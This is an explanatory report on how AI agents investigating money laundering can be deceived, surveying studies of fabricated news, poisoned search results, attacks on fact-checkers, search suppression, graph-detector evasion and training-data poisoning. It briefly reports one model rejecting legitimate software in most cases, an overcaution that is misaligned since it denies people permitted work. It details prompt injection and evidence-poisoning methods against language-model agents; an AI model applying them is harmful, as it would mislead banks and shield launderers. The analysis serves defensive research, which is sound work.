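Zhang and Stadie showed four models each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98 percent of the fabricated articles, but also 46 percent of the genuine passages. The most lenient, GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged 92 percent of the fabrications and 20 percent of the genuine news. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every fabrication, but also 68 percent of the genuine news.

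These flags are less useful than a reader might expect from the 98 percent figure. In the test, one passage in five was fabricated, so about a third of the flagged passages were fakes. If one page in a hundred were fabricated and the same rates held, an investigator would have to check around fifty flagged pages to find one fake.

When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A bank can't give its agent that hint, because nobody knows how many of the documents in a case are false. When the models made a forecast after a single search without the hint, 95 percent of their explanations gave the invented event as the reason, and only 6 percent included any doubt that it had happened.

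### How false content reaches the agent

The attack was much weaker when the article had to compete for a place in the search results. Under Protocol B, four of the five systems with simple search retrieved it in only 2 to 4 percent of runs on stock questions. The fifth, which matches by both keyword and meaning, retrieved it in 15 percent. When that system retrieved the article, 76 percent of opposing forecasts reversed, compared with 20 percent from random variation when it didn't. For a single search, then, the difficulty of getting the article retrieved limits the attack much more than any scepticism in the model.

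Publishing eight versions of the same story hardly helped the attacker, raising exposure from 21 to 28 percent. Four articles that covered the invented event from different angles raised it from 25 to 59 percent. Systems that run many searches per question found the article far more often, in about 90 percent of runs.

The low figures for a single search would probably not hold in an AML investigation. The stocks in the test belonged to companies with plenty of real news, which crowded out the fake news. A small foreign furniture company may have no press coverage, so a fake article about it could be the first result for its name. The agent will also normally read every invoice and contract the customer hands over, so a fraudster can get false claims to it without relying on a search engine.

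An attacker can also add text to a page that already ranks well in search results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this on deep-research agents, which run many web searches on a question and write a cited report. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few user-written pages, such as Reddit threads, for different questions. User-written pages made up 17 to 23 percent of everything they retrieved.

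The researchers chose the most frequently retrieved user-written page on each topic and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. They altered the search results on their way to the agent, so nothing false went onto the real web. The altered text reached three open-source agents in 57 to 76 percent of runs. The reports cited the page in 34 to 61 percent of all runs and named the invented product or business in 22 to 37 percent. In the runs where the text reached the agent, the naming rate was 38 to 51 percent. In another test with whole discussion threads, the planted text made up at most 4 percent of what the agents retrieved, but the naming rate was still 30 to 53 percent.

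All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers didn't attack OpenAI's or Google's commercial products. The agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 percent of the runs where they saw it, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0 to 30 percent, perhaps because models are more likely to treat unknown coins as suspect.

Zhang and colleagues also tried removing user-written pages, which blocks this attack. One agent then used an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and the quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and would barely fall if useful sources were lost. A bank could lose more than the score indicates, because victims of a fraudulent shop may complain on a forum long before a newspaper reports on it.

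### Attacks on automated fact-checkers

Automated fact-checkers come closer to investigating, because they look for evidence about a claim and then decide whether the claim is true. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022), Du, Bosselut and Manning added fabricated documents to the fact-checkers' sources and altered existing ones, which significantly reduced accuracy on three benchmarks. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) classifies ways of manipulating the evidence and tests how much the attacker needs to know. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys the work that followed. According to Qazi and colleagues, the survey lists 53 attacks, and fewer than a quarter have a matching defence.

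Newer fact-checkers are agents that split a claim into smaller questions, search for an answer to each and combine the results. This gives some protection, because a fake that supports the claim as a whole may not answer a narrower question, such as who first published the story. In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) overcame this protection by preparing false answers to the smaller questions that a checker was likely to ask. They added false documents equal to 1 percent of the genuine ones, about eight for a typical claim, and reversed 42 to 46 percent of the verdicts of two such agents. At 8 percent, they reversed 60 to 64 percent, while planted instructions reversed only 14 to 21 percent. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini.

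The attackers also used the checkers' published explanations to learn what evidence to contradict. A bank doesn't publish its reasoning, but it may have to ask the customer for documents, and a request for the contract with a particular foreign company reveals what the bank is worried about.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested four fact-checking methods on two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each checker received three documents about a claim, and the researchers replaced none, one, two or all of them with poisoned ones. The following results are for GPT-5.4 with STEEL, a method that assesses evidence in stages and keeps the raw documents away from the final decision:

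| Documents replaced | Accuracy with planted instructions | Accuracy with altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| One of three | 52.5% | 32.9% |
| Two of three | 53.3% | 17.1% |
| All three | 42.8% | 6.3% |

Accuracy was modest even with genuine documents because the checker had to choose the exact label out of six. Planted instructions had almost no effect until they were in every document, but a single document with altered facts seriously reduced accuracy. A bank that tests its agent only with planted instructions could therefore get a reassuring result even if the agent accepts doctored invoices.

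The researchers made the altered documents by changing decisive details, such as a name, date or amount, in real ones. Averaged over both models and all four methods, these did more damage than wholly invented text. Zhang and Stadie found the opposite with forecasts, where a genuine article with one changed fact reversed 32 percent of forecasts and an invented article reversed 74 percent. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues changed the fact that decided the answer and removed the true document, while one edited figure in a news story shifts a forecast only slightly. Financial documents are more like the fact-checking case, because a single changed name on a contract can decide whether a payment looks legitimate.

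Some answers were still right when every document was false, partly because the models had already learned the facts in training. An agent that investigates a small company founded last year has no facts about it from training.

Attackers don't always need to change the evidence. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) reworded only the claims, which cut the accuracy of fact-checkers with web search from 78.7 to 53.7 percent. A customer who describes their own business to the bank likewise chooses some of the words that the agent will search for.

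### False assurances that models ignored

False claims don't always mislead models. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, asked eight models to find security flaws in 100 short programs, then added false comments to the code. The comments said that a security team had audited and approved the code, and some also told the reviewer not to report the flaw. The share of flaws the models found rose or fell by at most 5 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Forged review records with named reviewers were no more effective on a subset of 30 programs.

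Thornton suggests the models resisted because they could compare the comments with the code. If a comment says a database query is safe but the next line shows that it isn't, the reviewer doesn't have to trust the comment. He contrasts this with reviews of scientific papers, where planted text has swayed models heavily and the verdict depends much more on judgement.

The comments in this test were fixed in advance, and the programs were short and artificial. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) instead adapted false safety claims to the reviewer and used claims that the reviewer couldn't check from the code. These claims succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against four detectors built on small or older models.

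These experiments suggest that a false claim succeeds when the reader can't check it against evidence outside the attacker's control. A news report about an event after the model's training is the extreme case. Code is a middle case, because the attacker writes both the comment and the program but can't make the program match a false comment without removing the flaw they want to keep. Similarly, a launderer can give any reason for a payment but still has to move the money, and the bank's ledger records the transfer.

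Where models can't check a claim, they seem to rely on signs of credibility, which a fraudster can easily add. In Wang and Saxena's tests, one false story succeeded every time it included a named source or a note of urgency and never when it had neither, although the claim stayed the same.

Susceptibility also depends on the model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 31 percent of the time. But the newer Claude Sonnet 5 followed fabricated news in 75 percent of the opposing stock forecasts, so one family of models can't be assumed immune. Training data may cover several established brands that a model could recommend, but it doesn't cover last week's news. Sonnet 4.6 was also too cautious in a separate test without any attack, where it rejected a legitimate piece of software in eight cases out of ten. A bank's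 agent that was equally cautious would escalate many honest new companies.

### A shell company with an invented trading history

Suppose the foreign company that receives the furniture importer's money is a shell, with no staff or stock. The launderer gives it a website listing ten years of projects, an article in what looks like a trade magazine, customer reviews and invoices. No single item is very persuasive, but together they look like independent confirmation.

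Chen and colleagues measured how much this kind of agreement helps an attacker. Averaged over the 13 models, one page with forged authority succeeded 14 percent of the time, and several apparently unrelated pages that agreed succeeded 25 percent of the time. When the pages also cited each other, the rate was 37 percent. Adding distinct sources helped the attacker, but repeating the same source did not. An agent that counts sources will overestimate the strength of the evidence if it can't see that one person wrote them all.

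Each part of the invented history is only as strong as the agent's means of checking it:

| Claim | What the launderer can supply | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The forty payments were deposits on furniture | Payment references and invoices | The importer's account, which should also show freight, rent and the occasional refund |
| The foreign company has traded for ten years | A website, an article and reviews | The date of incorporation in the company register |
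| The goods were on a particular ship | A copy of a shipping document | The carrier's own records |
| The two companies have different owners | A signed statement and register filings | Very little, if the register accepts filings without checking them |

A determined launderer can defeat some of these checks, for example by buying an old dormant company so that the incorporation date fits the story. This costs more than setting up a website and leaves its own records. The agent also needs access to the records it would check against. If it can read the customer's copy of a shipping document but not the carrier's records, it can't verify the document, just as a forecaster given an invented news story can't verify the story.

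None of these studies tested an AML agent, and their figures for forecasts shouldn't be read as estimates for investigations. Many of the stock forecasts were close to even, so a slight change in the evidence could reverse them, and one new event can be a good reason to change a prediction. A judgement about a customer depends more on what has already happened. Forty payments from strangers followed by a quick transfer abroad remain suspicious whatever appears in the trade magazine, and an agent that gives the ledger enough weight should be harder to mislead than a forecaster. But the customer can usually ensure that the agent reads the false documents, and the model has far less information about an obscure company than about a listed one.

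The forecasting results probably apply best to false accusations. If someone publishes an invented report that a business rival is under investigation for fraud, the agent again faces a recent event it can't verify. An ordinary person may have few other pages about them for the agent to weigh against the report. They also can't correct it if they don't know the bank has read it.

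## Keeping true evidence out of the agent's search results

A launderer whose crimes have already made the news can't hide them with false invoices, because the agent can still find the true reports. The launderer can instead try suppression, which means keeping the agent from finding true evidence, reading it or giving it weight. Suppression is hard to detect during an investigation because everything the agent reads may be genuine.

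### A hyphen in a name field

The most direct test on an AML product comes from Unit21, which sells agents that investigate fraud and money-laundering cases. Unit21 hired the security firm Doyensec to attack its platform, including the agents. *Risk Decisions in the Era of AI* (Perelman, 2026) describes the results. Perelman is Unit21's product marketing lead, and Doyensec doesn't appear to have published its own report, so the only account seems to be the vendor's.

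For one of its tasks, the agent searches the web for adverse media and looks up counterparties, the other parties to a customer's payments. The software built each search query by copying the name from the record. But search engines treat some characters as commands, and a hyphen directly before a word excludes every page containing that word. Doyensec created a record for a well-known subject and put a hyphen before the last name. The search then excluded the most relevant pages, and the agent wrote a summary that profiled somebody else and contained no adverse media.

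Databases had the same weakness before parametrised queries. Unit21 now strips the name of any characters that act as commands before sending the query. This is more dependable than filtering prompt injections, because a search engine has a limited set of operators, while almost any sentence might work as an instruction to a model. A bank should still test such a fix on real names, since many surnames contain a hyphen and some operators are ordinary words, such as OR.

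The agent could have noticed the problem without knowing about hyphens. If a search for a famous person returns no page containing their full name, the search has probably failed, and the agent should say so instead of reporting a clean record.

Doyensec also tested prompt injection extensively, according to Perelman, and found no exploitable path from start to finish. She credits the design, in which ordinary program code gathers the data and limits which tools the agent can use, so text in a name field can't become a tool call. But ordinary code also built the faulty search query. Perelman doesn't say how many injections Doyensec tried, on which model, or whether it tried to sway the written summary, which matters most to a launderer.

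### Removing a report from the search engine

Few suspects will find a fault like the hyphen, but anyone can try to get a report removed from the search engine. A common method abuses the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law under which search engines and web hosts avoid liability if they act quickly on complaints of copying. The fraudster copies a damaging article onto another site, backdates the copy and complains that the original was copied from it.

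Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm, kept true information out of search results for paying clients. *The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023) describes its methods, based on nearly 50,000 leaked company documents. In one case, a false copyright claim made a Mexican journalist take down his article about a surveillance company that audit records had linked to corruption and tax fraud. Eliminalia also sent takedown demands under European privacy law, some of them signed by an invented official of the European Commission.

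OCCRP's *Eliminalia* (2023), from a network of investigative journalists, counted more than 1,400 clients, dozens of them convicted or suspected of crimes. A man who had laundered money for a mafia boss paid €30,000 to remove 79 links, about €380 each. Two former co-owners of a bank in Andorra paid almost €245,000 to target articles about investigations into the bank's money laundering. These sums are small compared with what professional launderers move.

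People kept using the method after the firm was exposed. In *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024), Tax Policy Associates followed up a false notice against one of its own articles and found 180 notices with identical text, all from invented companies. In *The “Delete Negative Links” Industry*, from the same year, the security non-profit Qurium traced a false notice against a Peruvian report on money laundering to an Indian company. In OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), a man who had got a Georgian news outlet's YouTube channel taken down told an undercover reporter that his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000 for the service.

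The best-documented recent campaign followed an investigation into unlicensed online casinos. *Frivolous Google copyright claims ‘censor’ Investigate Europe gambling exposé* (Peigné, 2025) reports that unknown people sent Google more than 50 false copyright notices within about three months. In 39 of them, the sender posed as Investigate Europe, which had led the investigation, and accused its own media partners of copying. Articles by partners in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia disappeared from Google. The partners got them restored, but new complaints soon arrived. Even a temporary removal is enough for a launderer if the report is missing on the day the agent searches.

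Google told Peigné that it uses automated and human review to catch fraudulent notices. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google received more than five billion removal requests in 2025, mostly automated reports of piracy. Fraudsters also use forged court orders to get pages removed from search results. Harvard Law School's *Shine on* cites research by the law professor Eugene Volokh, who examined 700 court orders sent to Google over four years, found nearly 200 highly suspect and confirmed 80 as forgeries.

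Pages can also be removed from search results without a court order or a copyright claim. In 2025 someone exploited a Google tool that lets the public report dead pages. They reported real addresses with the capitalisation changed, and when Google's system found no page at the altered address, it dropped the real page too. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole*, the attacker removed three articles this way about a technology executive's arrest and the efforts to hide it, targeting them 30 times in under seven weeks. One of the journalists told 404 Media that he had noticed "by complete coincidence", when he searched for an exact title and got no results. Google has since fixed the fault.

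### Delisting by right

Europeans can also ask a search engine to delist a page, which removes it from the results for their name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) summarises the rules in *Search engine delisting* (2026). The page stays on the publisher's site and can still appear in other searches. If a person objects on grounds particular to their situation, the search engine must delist the page unless it can show compelling reasons to keep it, such as the public's interest in a senior official's recent corruption scandal.

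Delisting is a particular problem for an adverse-media agent because it affects only searches by name, which is how the agent usually searches. Results also depend on where the agent searches from, so the same bank could get different results in London and New York. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* gives the example of a page delisted for a man in the United Kingdom. Searchers there can't find the page under his name on any Google site, but searchers outside the country can still find it on non-European Google sites.

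Delisting often concerns the matters a bank looks for. Google says it leans towards delisting spent convictions, which the law disregards after a set time, and charges that ended in acquittal. *Three years of the Right to be Forgotten*, an analysis of 3.2 million web addresses that people had asked Google to delist, found that 17 percent of removals related to the requester's legal history. Just 1,000 requesters made 16 percent of the requests, which suggests that professionals file many of them. In 2018, a London judge ordered Google to remove links to old stories about a businessman's conviction, and a French court sided with a former finance chief whom regulators had fined over insider trading (Dissent, 2018, *Google Has to Hit Delete After Right to Be Forgotten*).

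Most people who use this right are probably not hiding anything that a bank needs, and an old conviction may have little bearing on a payment made last week. But requests from Poland grew from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, and Google approves about half, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026).

### Burying a report under friendly pages

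If a reputation firm can't get a report removed, it can push it down the search results. A contract from Eliminalia, one such firm, promised to move unwanted items to the third page. Rueckert reports that Qurium linked Eliminalia to 622 websites, many with names like those of real newspapers, and found 3,350 articles on them that named clients, usually favourably. Someone posted more than two million links to these sites on a community college's student forum to raise their search rankings. Google disputes that such links guarantee a better position.

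Some of the articles were about people who didn't exist. Eliminalia offered to invent a distinguished professional with the client's name and fill the search results with stories about him. Searches for a Spanish police officer accused of torture brought up a new poetry collection instead. Jeffrey Epstein's staff had used the same trick, according to TribLive's reporting on his emails. They promoted real namesakes, including a hair transplant doctor, and built a sports website for a fictional one. Writers in the Philippines rewrote the copy hundreds of times so it wouldn't look forced. A language model could now do the rewriting for very little money.

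Invented namesakes could work particularly well against Chernakov and colleagues' agent, because a page about a poet who shares the fraudster's name can score high on identity and close to zero on negativity.

Expensive reputation firms work with real institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a secretive firm tried (and failed)* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting, describes Terakeet, an American firm that typically charges $5 million to $10 million a year. It places flattering profiles of clients on the websites of universities and charities they have ties to. For one client, an ambassador, it pushed a damaging story off the first page of Google's results, and most users now find it on page five. Another client had admitted in 2020 to an illegal tax evasion scheme. By 2023, the first 100 results for his name included no prominent mention of the scheme.

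Terakeet aimed to make 80 percent of the first 30 search results favourable to Goldman Sachs' general counsel, who had met Epstein many times. It failed when the US Justice Department released 3.5 million pages of documents, over 10,000 of which named her, and the new coverage overwhelmed the friendly profiles. Burying bad coverage works best when there are only a few old stories and nobody is adding to them, which is probably the case for many mid-level fraudsters.

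These investigations show what happens to the search results people see. None of them tested an AI agent, but an agent that uses the same search engine starts from much the same list.

### How averaging rewards the person who buries reports

Chernakov and colleagues' agent reads ten search results and averages the page scores for each question. Suppose a search for a launderer's name returns six adverse pages that score 0.9 for negativity and four neutral pages that score 0.05. The mean is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.56. If a reputation firm then pushes four of the adverse pages out of the top ten, and neutral pages that also score 0.05 replace them, the mean drops to (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.22, even though no newspaper has retracted any of its coverage.

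Reading further down the list doesn't help if the agent keeps averaging. With 30 results, it would find all six adverse pages but also 24 neutral ones, and the mean would again be 0.22.

A bank could use the highest score instead of the mean, or the second highest. The three rules compare as follows:

| Adverse pages in the top ten | Mean | Highest score | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
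| 6 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the agent judges a customer by the highest-scoring page, a launderer has to remove or bury every adverse report to avoid being flagged. But a single false accusation can also decide the result, so a business rival can get an innocent customer into trouble with one invented article. If the agent uses the second-highest score instead, it takes two accusations to flag a customer, but the agent misses a lone true report. No formula can tell these cases apart from the scores, because one surviving true report and one false accusation produce exactly the same numbers. The agent has to find out who published the page and whether anything supports it. The highest score is therefore better used to choose which pages to examine more closely than to decide the case.

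In the real system, a model writes the final verdict, so the mean doesn't determine it. The model may well give two detailed reports of a fraud conviction more weight than eight flattering profiles, but however good its judgement, it can't use a page that the search didn't return.

### Names and languages that the search misses

Some suspects escape a search without paying anyone. Arabic, Russian and Chinese names have several accepted spellings in the Latin alphabet, and a customer may open an account under one while newspapers use another. WorkFusion sells an adverse-media agent that, according to its documentation, puts any name of more than one word in quotation marks. The search engine then looks for that exact phrase, which cuts out many irrelevant pages but can also exclude reports that spell the name differently or add a middle name.

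Language narrows the search further. Chernakov and colleagues' agent handles only English sources, and they tested it on politically exposed persons with names in Latin script. LexisNexis' *Negative News Search*, a help page for a commercial product, says the search returns mainly English articles and that 60 percent of the stories come from the United States. If the furniture importer's foreign buyer has been in trouble at home, the local press probably reported it in the local language.

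The agent can search for every spelling on the customer's identity documents, as well as the name in its original script. Each extra spelling returns more people with similar names, so the agent needs a date of birth, an address or a known business partner to identify the customer.

### Files too long to read in full

A customer can also hand over true evidence in a file so long that the agent reads little of it. Suppose the bank asks the importer for its contract with the foreign buyer and receives a 300-page bundle of about 200,000 tokens. Chernakov and colleagues' agent would split it into about 222 overlapping chunks of 1,000 tokens. If the agent fetched the five closest chunks for each of its three questions, the model would see at most 15 chunks, or about 7 percent of the file.

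The missing 93 percent is a biased sample. Asking how negative a description is will turn up passages that sound negative, but the damaging part of a contract may be a dry clause that lets the buyer redirect payments to a third company. A large file proves little by its length alone, because an honest customer's business may just have a lot of paperwork.

Other files are missing from the search results altogether. The agent's crawler is built for ordinary web pages, so it may miss a court judgment that exists only as a scanned document. The score is then the same as if the judgment didn't exist.

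The simplest remedy is to have the model read the whole file in order, one part at a time, and note anything relevant to the alert. This costs more and takes longer, so a bank might do this only for documents that the customer supplied to explain the suspicious payments. For other files, the agent should at least report how much of each one the model read.

### Why an empty result needs a search record

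Investigators often treat a clean search as evidence in the customer's favour. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds a damaging report when one exists. Suppose that one in ten customers under investigation has a damaging report in the press. If the search finds 90 percent of such reports and never produces a false match, a clean result lowers the chance that a report exists from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If suppression cuts the search's success rate to 30 percent, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7 percent, but the agent would describe the result in the same reassuring words.

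"No adverse media found" is also vague because banks search in different ways. As Hogan Lovells' *Anti-money laundering new guidance on adverse/negative news screening* points out, there is no universally agreed method, and British industry guidelines recommend such searches without prescribing how to run them. A reviewer can judge an empty result only if the agent records how it got it:

- the exact query as the search engine received it, with the date, the search engine and the country
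- the spellings and languages it tried
- how many results it read, and how many of them named the customer
- which pages failed to load, and how much of each long file the model read

A record of the exact query would have made the hyphen in Doyensec's test easy to see. Ordinary program code should write this record, because a model that summarises its own search may leave out the failures.

A second search can then show whether the first one missed something. The Freedom of the Press Foundation article that disappeared from Google still appeared at the top of the results on Bing and DuckDuckGo. A search for the customer's company or business partners can find a page that Google has delisted only for the customer's name. A newspaper's own archive doesn't depend on Google. To defeat all of these searches, a launderer has to get the article deleted at its source, which is harder, although Eliminalia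 sometimes managed it.

The agent can also look for signs of suppression in Lumen, a public database that archives takedown requests and records which pages they targeted. It held more than 25 million requests by 2023, according to Rueckert. An investigator who finds a false copyright notice against an article about the customer learns that the article exists and that somebody wanted it removed, and has a title and address to look up. The notice doesn't prove that the customer sent it, since senders use false names and Lumen doesn't verify the requests.

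## Misleading transactions, labels and stored cases

When an agent can't trust documents or search results, it can turn to the bank's own ledger, verdicts on earlier alerts and notes in old case files. A launderer can't edit these records but can influence what goes into them.

### Making an account look ordinary

The furniture importer set off an alert because forty payments in three weeks didn't fit its history. A more patient launderer would have built a suitable history first, with months of small sales, rent and freight bills, and then spread the forty payments over a year.

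The oldest trick of this kind is structuring, or smurfing, which means splitting a large sum into payments too small to attract attention. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals deposit less than that at a time. Banks respond by setting lower alert thresholds and keeping them secret.

Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, tested whether launderers had learned the secret thresholds of Spar Nord, a Danish bank where Jensen works. If they had, too many payments would fall just below a threshold and too few just above it. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the payments further from the threshold, used it to estimate how many payments to expect near the threshold, and compared that estimate with the actual number. In simulations with 250,000 transactions, the method detected smurfing that affected 0.1 percent of them. With 50,000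 transactions, it missed smurfing at 0.1 percent but detected it at 0.5 percent.

The bank's real data showed no sign of smurfing, and the pattern of payments didn't change when the bank moved its threshold. This is decent evidence that the thresholds hadn't leaked. These checks are less likely to reveal launderers who don't know the threshold and stay far below it, because their payments don't bunch anywhere. But those launderers have to make many more payments.

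Launderers can also change the route the money takes. *TransXion* (2026), a simulated dataset for testing anti-money-laundering systems, includes four such changes: adding intermediary accounts, merging accounts that behave alike, splitting a flow among several recipients, and adjusting amounts or dates. A program searches for sequences of these changes that get past a trained monitor. Real launderers face risks that are absent from this search, because every extra account needs an owner who might talk or steal, and every delay gives the authorities more time to freeze the money.

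Such changes can mislead an investigative agent even after an alert, because the agent has to choose which transfers to follow. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with 24 real laundering cases and 5.05 million transfers of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It gives the agent a few clues and lets it decide which accounts to pursue. If every account passes money to five others, an agent that follows the trail for four steps has 625 accounts to check at the last step. If the launderer adds five decoy transfers at each account, the agent has 10,000 to check.

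### How FRAUDAR deals with camouflage

Fraud rings can also add links to honest accounts. A fake account that reviews only the ring's paying customers is easy to spot, so its owner has it review famous restaurants too. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents a detection method that this camouflage can't weaken. The method was built to catch fake reviews and followers, but the idea applies to any network of accounts.

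FRAUDAR looks for groups of reviewers and restaurants with unusually many links between them. It scores each group by dividing the total weight of its links by the combined number of reviewers and restaurants. A link to a restaurant with *d* reviews has the weight 1 ÷ log(*d* + 5), so links to popular restaurants count for less.

Suppose 20 fake accounts each review the same 10 restaurants, which have no other reviews. Compare them with 20 honest diners who have all reviewed the same 10 famous restaurants. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

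| Group | Links inside the group | Reviews per restaurant | Weight of each link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake ring | 200 | 20 | 0.311 | 2.07 |
| Fake ring after each account also reviews 50 famous restaurants | 200 | 20 | 0.311 | 2.07 |
| Honest diners | 200 | 5,000 | 0.117 | 0.78 |

Without the discount for popularity, all three groups would score 200 ÷ 30 = 6.67, and the honest diners would look as suspicious as the ring. The camouflage in the second row has no effect because the extra reviews go to restaurants outside the group, so they change neither the links inside it nor the popularity of the ring's customers. If the weights depended on how many reviews an account writes, a fake account could make each fake review count for less by writing many harmless ones.

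FRAUDAR looks for the densest group by starting with the whole network and repeatedly removing the member whose absence leaves the remaining group with the highest score. It then returns the highest-scoring group from any step. Hooi and colleagues proved that this group scores at least half as high as the highest-scoring group in the network.

This proof also limits how much fraud can stay hidden. Suppose the best group FRAUDAR finds scores 0.5 and is honest. No group in the network can then score above 1.0, so the links inside a ring of 20 fake accounts and 10 restaurants can weigh at most 30 in total. If at least half of each restaurant's reviews are fake, a restaurant reviewed by all 20 accounts has at most 40 reviews, and each link weighs at least 1 ÷ log(45) = 0.263. The ring may therefore still escape notice, but only if it sells at most 30 ÷ 0.263 = 114 of the 200 fake reviews it could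 post.

The limit can be strict on real data. In a TripAdvisor network, a ring of 50 accounts that served 100 customers could escape detection only if it wrote fewer than 100 of the 5,000 possible reviews. On Twitter, FRAUDAR found a group in which 4,031 accounts followed 4,313 others, with 68 percent of all possible links present. In a sample checked by hand, 57 percent of the followers were fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12 percent of randomly chosen accounts.

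FRAUDAR works less well against money laundering, which doesn't always create dense groups. The importer's forty payers each have one link to the same company, so the same formula gives the group only 0.26, well below the honest diners' score. A chain of shell companies that pass money along would also score low. The method would be more useful against a ring that uses the same money mules (people who move criminal money through their own accounts) for many companies.

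### Attacks on detectors that learn from the network

Newer detectors often use graph neural networks, which score an account or payment partly by the accounts connected to it. These networks can learn patterns that FRAUDAR's fixed formula misses, such as chains and loops. But fraudsters choose many of their own connections, so they control some of the model's input.

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, tested this with synthetic bank data. Their simulated launderer could redirect illicit payments only to other accounts already involved in laundering, and couldn't change the amounts, dates or senders. An algorithm chose the redirections that would most reduce the detector's performance. They measured performance with a score that combines the share of illicit payments the detector catches and the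 share of its flags that are correct.

Targeted redirections of illicit payments lowered the detector's score by up to a fifth. Random redirections did much less damage, so a launderer gains little from shuffling payments without knowing how the detector works. The attack also needed many changes, since redirecting 5 percent or fewer of the illicit payments lowered the score by less than 5 percent. Training the detector on attacked data made it much more robust, with little effect on its ordinary performance. The simulated launderer knew the model's exact parameters and the whole payment network, which no real customer does, so the result is close to a worst case.

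Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, assumed less knowledge. Their attackers couldn't see the detector and practised on a simpler substitute, although they still knew the network and some of the labels. They added fake members, such as new accounts or reviews, to make a gang's existing fraud look innocent. The table shows the share of fraud that two detectors missed before and after the attack:

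| Data | CARE-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 48% → 88% | 22% → 41% |
| Restaurant reviews | 30% → 56% | 28% → 30% |
| Medical insurance claims | 16% → 19% | 16% → 27% |

The results vary too much for a bank to assume that its own detector is either safe or broken. Larger gangs evaded detection more often. On the fake-news data, CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48 to 59 percent for the smallest gangs and from 55 to 99 percent for the largest.

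Fraudsters may not need to know which type of detector a bank uses. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that changes to card transactions designed to fool one type of model also misled a model of a different type.

Some detectors now include a language model that reads the text attached to accounts. Fraudsters can respond by writing like ordinary users, a tactic that *CAMERA* (2026) calls semantic camouflage and tries to detect. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) suggests that attackers who can't see the network could also use public usernames and profiles to guess which accounts are linked. This would work better on a social network than at a bank, where customers can't look up one another's profiles.

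### Teaching a system the wrong lessons

Detectors learn from labelled examples, so an attacker who gets false labels into the training data can change the detector. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that this takes little access. They attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail.

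The attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labels it as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words indicate spam. Suppose a supplier's name appears in 5 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam, which gives it a raw spam score of 0. After 101 attack messages containing it, its score rises to about 0.95. An attack that controlled 1 percent of the training messages made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail, enough to make most people turn it off. The 1 percent is slightly misleading, because each attack message was enormous. At 2 percent of the messages, the attack contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail and ordinary spam combined.

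A narrower attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker could guess 30 percent of the message's words, the attack changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the targeted messages. It used 300 messages against an inbox of 5,000.

Both attacks cause false alarms, whereas most launderers want to be overlooked. Spammers have tried to make Gmail's filter overlook them by reporting their spam as legitimate. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences, describes at least four mass campaigns of false "not spam" reports between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say whether any succeeded. Kaspersky's researchers, writing on Securelist, considered poisoned training data far more dangerous to one of their spam models than messages designed to evade it, because attackers couldn't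 query the model directly.

A bank's customers can indirectly get themselves labelled "not suspicious" by getting an alert closed. If the bank trains its monitoring system on closed cases, a wrongly cleared customer becomes a training example of legitimate behaviour.

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 closed alerts. In 40 of them, a young company collected money from many individuals and sent it abroad, and investigators escalated 30 of the 40. A system trained on this data estimates that about 75 percent of such cases are suspicious. A ring then sets up 60 more companies with the same pattern and convincing paperwork, and the AI agent clears them all. Once these cases are added to the training data, only 30 of the 100 such cases are labelled suspicious, so the estimate drops to 30 percent, although the ring supplied only 0.6 percent of the data.

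The mistake can then reinforce itself. A lower score means fewer alerts about this pattern, so investigators have fewer chances to discover the error unless the bank re-examines closed cases. The risk is greater if the same agent closes most alerts, because it repeats its errors. Human investigators would probably disagree about some of the 60 companies and escalate a few.

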